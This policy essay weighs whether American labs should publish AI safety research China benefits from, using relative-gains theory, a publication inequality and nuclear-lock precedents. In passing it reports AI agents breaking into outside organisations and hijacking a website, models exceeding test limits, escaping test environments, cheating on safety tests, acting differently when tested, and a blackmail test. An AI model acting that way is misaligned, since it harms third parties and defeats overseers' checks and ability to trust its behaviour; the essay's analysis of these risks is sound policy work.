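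Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Xi urged the two countries to work together on AI's security risks, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Their agreement did not involve specialists comparing tests. Neither government appears to have announced that the November round of the dialogue took place. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

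The governments have also not explained publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, and they would need to agree on which events to report. If an AI agent escaped a test in Hangzhou and attacked an American company, a quick warning could help both governments treat the attack as an accident and contain it. If the agent escaped but did no damage, China would have less reason to report it, even though the cause might interest alignment researchers just as much. A channel limited to emergencies would therefore share warnings more often than explanations of what went wrong.

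Restrictions continued during these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American commerce department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents through overseas data centres. Bessent argued that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Both governments seem to have decided that they can discuss safety while limiting each other's access to technology, an approach closer to Cold War arms control than to the open cooperation described in China's official texts.

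### Who learns from the talks

Melanie Hart, a China specialist who has worked at the State Department, has accused China of using earlier talks to gather information. Even a discussion of safety can reveal what a country's best models can do. For example, an American official who asked how China would contain an agent that could break into power stations might suggest that an American laboratory had built one. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models than their Chinese rivals, so American officials probably have more to reveal by accident.

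The former American officials whose views Chow reported think the talks also inform Washington. Their case is stronger because Chinese officials can read long safety reports from Anthropic and OpenAI without a meeting, whereas many of the equivalent Chinese documents do not exist. In that respect, American officials may have more to learn from the talks.

These views are compatible, since each side can gather information while giving some away. Hart's charge would count heavily against the talks if Chinese officials had listened carefully and offered nothing in return, but much less if both sides had exchanged information as diplomats normally do. The governments published only brief accounts of the Geneva meeting, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

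The negotiators can reduce the risk by choosing subjects that reveal little about how to build a stronger model, such as how to keep a model from recognising a safety test. Sharing the results for an unreleased model would reveal a great deal. They could begin with methods that both countries already use, such as tests for cheating by coding agents, and exchange their written procedures at the same time. Each side could then check what it had received before deciding whether to offer more.

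## Does unequal benefit weaken the case for publishing without a return?

China probably learns more from American alignment research than the United States learns from Chinese research. To some American policymakers, that looks like a reason to stop publishing freely. The argument for restriction has four premises:

1. China gains more from shared safety research than it gives back.
2. The gain improves China's competitive position.
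3. China's stronger position harms the United States.
4. Withholding the research would prevent the gain or win something in exchange.

Restriction makes sense only for research that satisfies all four.

### Who gains more

The claim that China gains more is easiest to defend for findings and tests. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) judged that the United States clearly led China in technical safety work. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese developers test for the most serious risks far less than American companies do, partly because government rules already take up so much of their effort. Chinese developers therefore have more room to improve and can learn a lot from published tests.

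The claim is weaker for research materials. American alignment researchers use Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm, so a tally that omits them would understate what the United States receives. RAND also says Americans could learn from China about incident reporting. In early 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing how such a system might work.

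The United States may be better off publishing even if China gains more. Suppose publishing a paper is worth two units of benefit to the United States and three to China. Americans are still two units better off than if the paper had been kept secret. The case for restriction depends on what China could do with its gain.

### Safety research that improves capabilities

RAND describes three ways safety research can help a rival compete. Some methods, such as preference training, make a model both safer and more useful. Developers can repurpose other methods, for example by using a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Safety research can also supply ideas that later lead to better models, as interpretability has a few times. In 2022, Stanford researchers designing a more efficient alternative to the standard language model architecture drew on Anthropic's study of how models copy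 patterns from earlier in a text. Designs that need less computing power are especially valuable to Chinese developers, who struggle to get advanced chips.

But chips themselves probably matter much more. Chris McGuire calls computing power the most critical input to AI development in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He worked on AI policy towards China in President Biden's National Security Council and now favours much tighter export controls. He estimates that in 2026 China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms. If so, a typical safety paper can do little to close the gap.

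Restriction would also come too late for preference training, the clearest example, because Chinese developers have used it for years. A new policy could affect only new research, much of which has little competitive value. For instance, a better way to tell whether a model recognises a safety test wouldn't make the model cheaper to run or better at writing code.

### When relative gains matter

Political scientists have long argued about whether a rival's gain is a loss. In the 1980s, Robert Keohane and others held that governments could often cooperate because each cared mainly about how well it did itself. Joseph Grieco disagreed in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). With no world government to protect them, he argued, countries have to worry that a partner who gains more today will use the advantage against them later. He expressed the worry as a formula:

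utility = own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain)

Here k measures how much a government minds falling behind. It is zero for a government that cares only about its own gain, and Grieco expected it to be higher between adversaries than between allies. For the paper worth two units to the United States and three to China, utility is 2 − k. The American government should therefore accept the unequal gain unless k is above 2, meaning it minds each unit of China's lead more than twice as much as it values a unit of its own gain.

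In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) explained why concern about relative gains varies. The governments in his model care only about their own welfare, but they start to worry about relative gains when a partner could benefit from using its advantage to attack. If war would cost too much, the worry fades. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay for students, concludes that theorists should explain concern for relative gains rather than assume it.

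For AI, the explanation would have to show how China could use a gain from safety research against the United States. McGuire fears that China's use of AI in cyberattacks and in military and intelligence operations may soon be the largest threat to American security. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), arms also help a country get its way in disputes that never lead to war. If AI has the same effect, a stronger China could win concessions on trade or Taiwan without attacking.

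The most extreme possibility is that the first country to build a very powerful AI could dominate all others. The 2024 essay points out that theories of repeated cooperation assume the players will meet again, an assumption that fails if one can eliminate the other. Someone who expects this should have a very high k and oppose sharing anything that might speed China up. But they should also want assurance that China's system would stay under human control, because a dominant AI that nobody controlled would be worse for both countries.

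Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains matter less when there are many competitors. This helps little here, since only American and Chinese companies are near the front in AI, and Snidal accepted that relative gains do impede cooperation between two rivals. More useful here is his finding that they matter much less if the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. That game, which Axelrod's tournaments used, fits poorly if American laboratories benefit from safer Chinese systems whatever China does. Only a strong concern for relative gains would then make them withhold their research.

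In their exchange *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. He thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons why governments are sensitive to relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the relative-gains problem shrinks as the number of countries grows.

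Publication also differs from a private deal between two governments because America's allies can read the paper too. If the contest is between groups of allies, publishing an American paper shifts the balance towards China less than giving it to China alone would.

### What withholding could achieve

Withholding a finding from China would also mean withholding it from most American researchers, and Chinese researchers might discover it anyway. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would eventually find most of what Americans find, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. AI progress has since sped up, according to METR's assessment of Anthropic.

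Withholding alignment research delays a competitor's progress on safety as well as capability. Suppose an American company finds a way to stop agents from attacking outside computers and keeps it secret. A Chinese company that takes eight months to find the same method may run unsafe agents in the meantime. The delay would benefit Americans only if the method's value to a competitor exceeded its value in preventing attacks.

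Withholding American safety research might win concessions from China, but only if China's government wants the research enough to make them. There is little sign that it does. According to McGuire, the American side sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, while the Chinese side sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Chinese officials apparently cared most about getting chips. Chinese academics and engineers would miss American safety papers most, but they can't grant what Washington wants, such as fuller government disclosure.

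### Targeted dialogue under pressure

McGuire has a more ambitious plan for gaining leverage. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, before the 2026 summit in Beijing, he proposed talks that dealt only with safety, combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. He argued that China would not negotiate seriously on AI safety while it thought it could catch up, and would treat limits on its AI as a form of arms control, which Chinese military strategists regard as a way for great powers to protect their advantages.

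McGuire put the American lead at eight months and thought that much tighter controls could stretch it to 18 to 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would accept limits on its own in exchange. It would also be more likely to keep its promises, because superior American models could help detect cheating. He rejected loosening the controls because that would leave Washington relying on China's goodwill, and he thought it would be reckless to wait for a disaster to change Chinese minds.

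One problem is that a country with a two-year lead would have less reason to accept limits on its own models, and China would want those limits from the deal. McGuire's main historical example also fits another of his options better. He says that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, then signed two agreements within nine months. On his account, a shared fright produced those agreements, and he gives no example of a widening technological gap leading to one.

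Washington has since tried something close to this combination, although its talks with Beijing are part of a wider trade negotiation, which McGuire wanted to avoid. There is no clear sign yet that the lead has grown. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. McGuire measured the lead differently, so the two figures don't show that it has shrunk.

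McGuire's plan relies on chips for leverage and doesn't require American laboratories to stop publishing safety research. He objects to helping China "develop advanced AI models", but he accepts that both countries want to prevent terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon, and that prevention will require cooperation in the long run. A government could follow his advice on chips and still encourage companies to publish, for example, better ways of keeping dangerous biology out of training data.

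### Accidents that cross borders

The opposing argument is that an accident involving a Chinese AI system could harm Americans, so Americans benefit when their research makes such an accident less likely, even if China gives them nothing in return.

Accidents with AI agents already affect outside organisations. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several from 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also went beyond the limits of their safety tests, and OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Most of the known cases involved American models, which gives Chinese readers a reason to want American companies to publish and use safety research too. Agents run by a Chinese company could likewise hijack an American website.

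Misuse is a similar problem. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, so a criminal in any country could use one to attack an American hospital. Julian Gewirtz, formerly the senior China official on the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that greater capability makes both countries more vulnerable. Sheehan said in the same conversation that Chinese capabilities matter even if the United States stays ahead, so Washington should want China to test its own models better. He thought the two sides could share fairly general information about their methods, but he wasn't proposing joint tests.

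The argument is weakest on whether Chinese developers would use what Americans publish, since a paper can prevent accidents at DeepSeek or Alibaba only if it changes what they do. There is some evidence of use. Concordia AI ran Anthropic's blackmail test on DeepSeek's model, and DeepSeek's release policy borrows ideas that began in American company policies. But a test only reveals problems, and outsiders don't yet know whether DeepSeek fixed the ones Concordia found.

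### A model of the decision

A single inequality can combine the two arguments. An American laboratory that wants to do what is best for Americans should publish a safety finding if:

s · d · (1 − r) · L > c + m · V

The symbols have these meanings:

- **L** is the total loss from an accident with a Chinese system.
- **s** is the share of that loss that Americans would bear.
- **d** is the amount by which the finding lowers the probability of the accident, if Chinese developers otherwise behave as before.
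- **r** is risk compensation, the fraction of the improvement that developers cancel by moving faster or taking more risks.
- **c** is the competitive cost to the United States.
- **m** is the probability that withholding the finding would win a return from China.
- **V** is the value of that return.

The left side is the harm that publication would spare Americans on average, and the right side is what they would give up. The following numbers are invented and are not estimates of any real risk.

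Let L be 1,000, s be 0.8 and d be 0.005. The finding cuts the chance of an accident by half a percentage point, for example from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Without risk compensation, the benefit of publication is 0.8 × 0.005 × 1,000, or 4. Let c be 1, m be 0.1 and V be 5. The loss from publication is then 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.5.

| Risk compensation (r) | Benefit of publishing | Cost of publishing | Better choice |
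|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | Publish |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | Publish |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Withhold |
| 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.5 | Withhold |

The laboratory should publish if r is below 0.625. If r is exactly 1, Chinese developers take enough extra risks to cancel the whole safety gain. If r is above 1, the left side is negative, because the extra risks outweigh the gain and the finding makes an accident more likely.

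Unequal benefit is not a separate reason to withhold a paper. Reciprocity affects the decision only through m · V, the return that withholding might win. How little China gave for earlier American papers is irrelevant, because withholding the next one can't change it. China's gain matters only to the extent that it raises c. A government that worries about relative gains can set c higher, but it has to explain how the Chinese gain would hurt Americans.

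If withholding had no chance of winning a return, the laboratory's loss from publishing would fall from 1.5 to 1. The laboratory would still publish at an r of 0.4 and withhold at 0.8, so China's failure to reciprocate wouldn't explain either decision. With these numbers, the hope of a return changes the choice only if r is between 0.625 and 0.75. That hope would matter much more if withholding were likely to win one. At an r of 0.4, the laboratory should withhold once the chance of winning the return exceeds 28 percent.

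The result also depends on whom an accident would harm. If r is 0.4, publishing is worthwhile only if Americans would bear more than half of the loss. An AI failure that shut down a Chinese city's hospitals might not meet that condition, while a leaked pathogen or an uncontrolled computer attack more plausibly would.

The inequality leaves out the value of a published paper to other American researchers, who would also lose access if the laboratory kept it private. If that value were one unit, the laboratory should publish even at an r of 0.8. The variables are also linked in practice. A method that makes AI agents much more reliable would raise both d and c, and it would tempt companies to use agents in more dangerous places, which would raise r.

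### How large risk compensation might be

RAND compares safety methods to seat belts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. Suppose a Chinese company runs AI agents in ten power stations, and each station has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, so the company can expect 0.1 accidents a year. A new American method that halves the risk at each station would reduce the total to 0.05.

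Encouraged by the improvement, the company expands to 16 stations. It can now expect 0.08 accidents, so the total has fallen by 0.02 instead of 0.05, and r is 0.6. If it expands to 20 stations, it can expect as many accidents as before it adopted the method, and r is 1. If it expands to 30, it can expect 0.15 accidents, more than before, and r is 2.

Research on road safety suggests that full compensation is possible but not typical. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled the benefit of new car safety rules by driving more dangerously, but later studies of seat belts have mostly found much smaller effects. Nobody seems to have measured r for AI developers. Developers may respond more strongly than drivers because they compete with one another and because poor reliability is one of the main things keeping their agents out of important jobs.

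The size of r probably varies a great deal between methods. A technique that makes an agent dependable enough for a power station leads to wider use. A filter that removes information about pathogens from training data does not, because few customers were waiting for it before buying the model. A test may lead a company to hold a model back if it reveals a danger, or to release one too early if the test is weak and the model scores well.

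RAND is particularly concerned that a safety method could make a military AI system just reliable enough for Chinese commanders to trust it in a crisis while it was still prone to serious errors. This is a good reason to be careful with methods for controlling weapons or battlefield agents, but it hardly applies to a test of whether a chatbot answers honestly.

### Sharing safety technology for nuclear weapons

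The best-known precedent for helping a rival with safety is the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in 1962. The Soviet Union did not have to provide a design of its own in return.

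*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines why the United States has shared nuclear safety technology with some countries and not others, comparing its dealings with the Soviet Union, post-Soviet Russia, China and Pakistan. Earlier explanations focused on political drawbacks and the danger of spreading weapons technology. Ding found that the complexity of the safety technology also mattered. American officials could explain an early permissive action link (PAL) without revealing how a weapon worked. More advanced systems were harder to separate from the weapon's design, and useful help with them required experts to share tacit know-how and trust one another.

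Such trust takes years to build. According to RAND's analysis of what the history of PALs can teach about AI, earlier contact between experts helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other conditions favoured sharing. American policymakers also feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, a form of risk compensation.

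In alignment, publication may be enough to share a simple test or a clear finding, but not complicated methods. If American and Chinese researchers stop talking to each other, the US government may find it hard to pass on a complex safeguard later, even if it wants to. This is a reason to keep up contact even while the two sides exchange little of value.

The Soviet case shows that a government can sensibly help a rival without a return, but not how often that is true of AI. Preference training makes a model more useful, whereas a PAL doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Governments could order their forces to install PALs, but they can't direct private AI companies as easily. Ding also compared only a few cases, all with the United States as the supplier, and nobody can say how many accidents the shared technology prevented.

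### What China did with nuclear know-how

Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China was unequal from the start. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who took part in much of this work, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the United States was pre-eminent in nuclear science, power, safety and security, while China was a latecomer and eager to learn. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories in the 1990s ended amid American accusations of Chinese espionage.

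Cooperation later resumed in other forms. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects such as protection against nuclear terrorism. In 2016, the two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), but experts from both countries met at the centre again in July 2026.

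Analysts disagree about what the United States gained from helping China's civil nuclear industry. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* presents it as a warning, arguing that China built its industry in considerable part by systematically acquiring foreign technology, then put expansion ahead of safety while regulators failed to keep up. Yanliang Pan's history of nuclear diplomacy between the two countries concludes that steady engagement has benefited both of them and global security.

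The Haiyang power station in Shandong, shown in a photograph with Pan's article, could support either view. Its first two reactors are AP1000s, a design by the American company Westinghouse with emergency cooling that can work without pumps or outside power. In 2024, Chinese builders were adding units of a Chinese version of the design. Americans helped China build safer reactors and China learned to make its own, so both d and c in the model were real.

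Ding's research suggests that China uses safety knowledge when it has a strong reason to. He told Schmidt Sciences, which funded his work, that China has a remarkable safety record in nuclear power and civil aviation and often leads the world on safety measures. This counts against the claim that Chinese officials sacrifice safety for growth, at least in those industries. The aviation record is the stronger evidence, because serious nuclear accidents are so rare that a careless operator could avoid one for decades. But aviation and nuclear power are mature industries with strict regulators, and Chinese AI companies have so far faced more pressure to censor their models than to test them for loss of control.

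### Which kinds of research are safer to share

Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish four dangers in working with a rival. Joint research could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival's AI more than one's own. It could also reveal other sensitive information or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. They applied these tests to four areas of research:

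| Research area | Example | Main danger in joint work | Suitability for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Revealing details of hardware, or hiding a backdoor in the checking system | Better |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | Steering a standard to one country's advantage | Better |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety experiments | Misusing or tampering with the equipment | Harder |
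| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help hackers | Revealing how to draw out a model's full abilities | Harder |

A method for evaluating a model's safety can easily become a way to improve the model, because testers have to get the best performance they can from it to find out whether it is dangerous. Researchers found that asking models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks. The instruction is useful in safety tests, and some developers have since built it into their reasoning models. The problem is harder with weapons, where a precise measure of progress could guide someone trying to build a dangerous model.

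Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues looked at the risks of cooperation and left the benefits to later research, so their ranking can't show what is most worth sharing. Protocols carry little risk partly because they record what both sides already know. They may also reduce accidents less than a new test would. In the model, both c and d could be small.

Their analysis also concerns joint work, which carries risks that publication does not. A partner with access to a shared computer system could tamper with it, but nobody can plant a backdoor in an American laboratory by reading its papers. Some research that is too risky for a joint project may therefore be safe to publish. For verification, joint work may be better than publication, because Chinese officials might not trust a published American design unless their own experts had helped build and attack it.

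RAND is more cautious and recommends that the government avoid technical subjects altogether, in favor of topics such as risk management, red lines and how to run a safety institute. This rule is simple to apply, but it would exclude work on verification, which Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues think rivals can often share without improving anyone's AI. Even a plain-English instruction, such as telling a model to think step by step, can make it more capable. Officials would do better to ask what a developer could build with the information.

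### Three policies

Under full openness, American laboratories would publish all their safety research. This policy costs little to administer and gives every American researcher access to the same knowledge. It is the right choice for most findings about how models fail, such as evidence that they behave differently during tests, because a rival gains little from such findings except a warning. But publishing everything would also release methods for getting a model to produce its best plan for a biological weapon.

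Selective openness keeps publication as the default but allows exceptions. A laboratory might publish the result of a weapons test but withhold the questions, or release a method for monitoring agents after removing a trick that makes them faster. It could also share sensitive details privately with government testers. The main difficulty is deciding who chooses what to withhold. Companies already have commercial reasons for secrecy, so they may describe a trade secret as a security risk. Outsiders could not tell, for example, how much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment needed protection. An independent reviewer with access to the full document would help, if the company couldn't overrule them.

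Conditional exchange means each side gives something only if the other does. It is unlikely to work for ordinary papers, for the reasons that make m small, but it suits information that laboratories would not publish anyway. For example, Anthropic and Moonshot could each describe an unpublished incident in which an agent escaped its test environment. Neither would have to reveal model weights or training methods. Each could start with an old incident it had already fixed and stop if the other's account was useless. They might first need permission under American export rules, and under China's draft controls if those take effect.

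The policies are compatible. An American laboratory could publish its evidence that models cheat on safety tests, withhold the prompts that draw out their most dangerous abilities, and offer an incident report to a Chinese company that had supplied one of its own. If it found a serious flaw in a Chinese open-weight model, it could also warn the developer before publishing, as security researchers often do with ordinary software. The developer would then have time to release a repaired version, which would also protect American companies that use the model.
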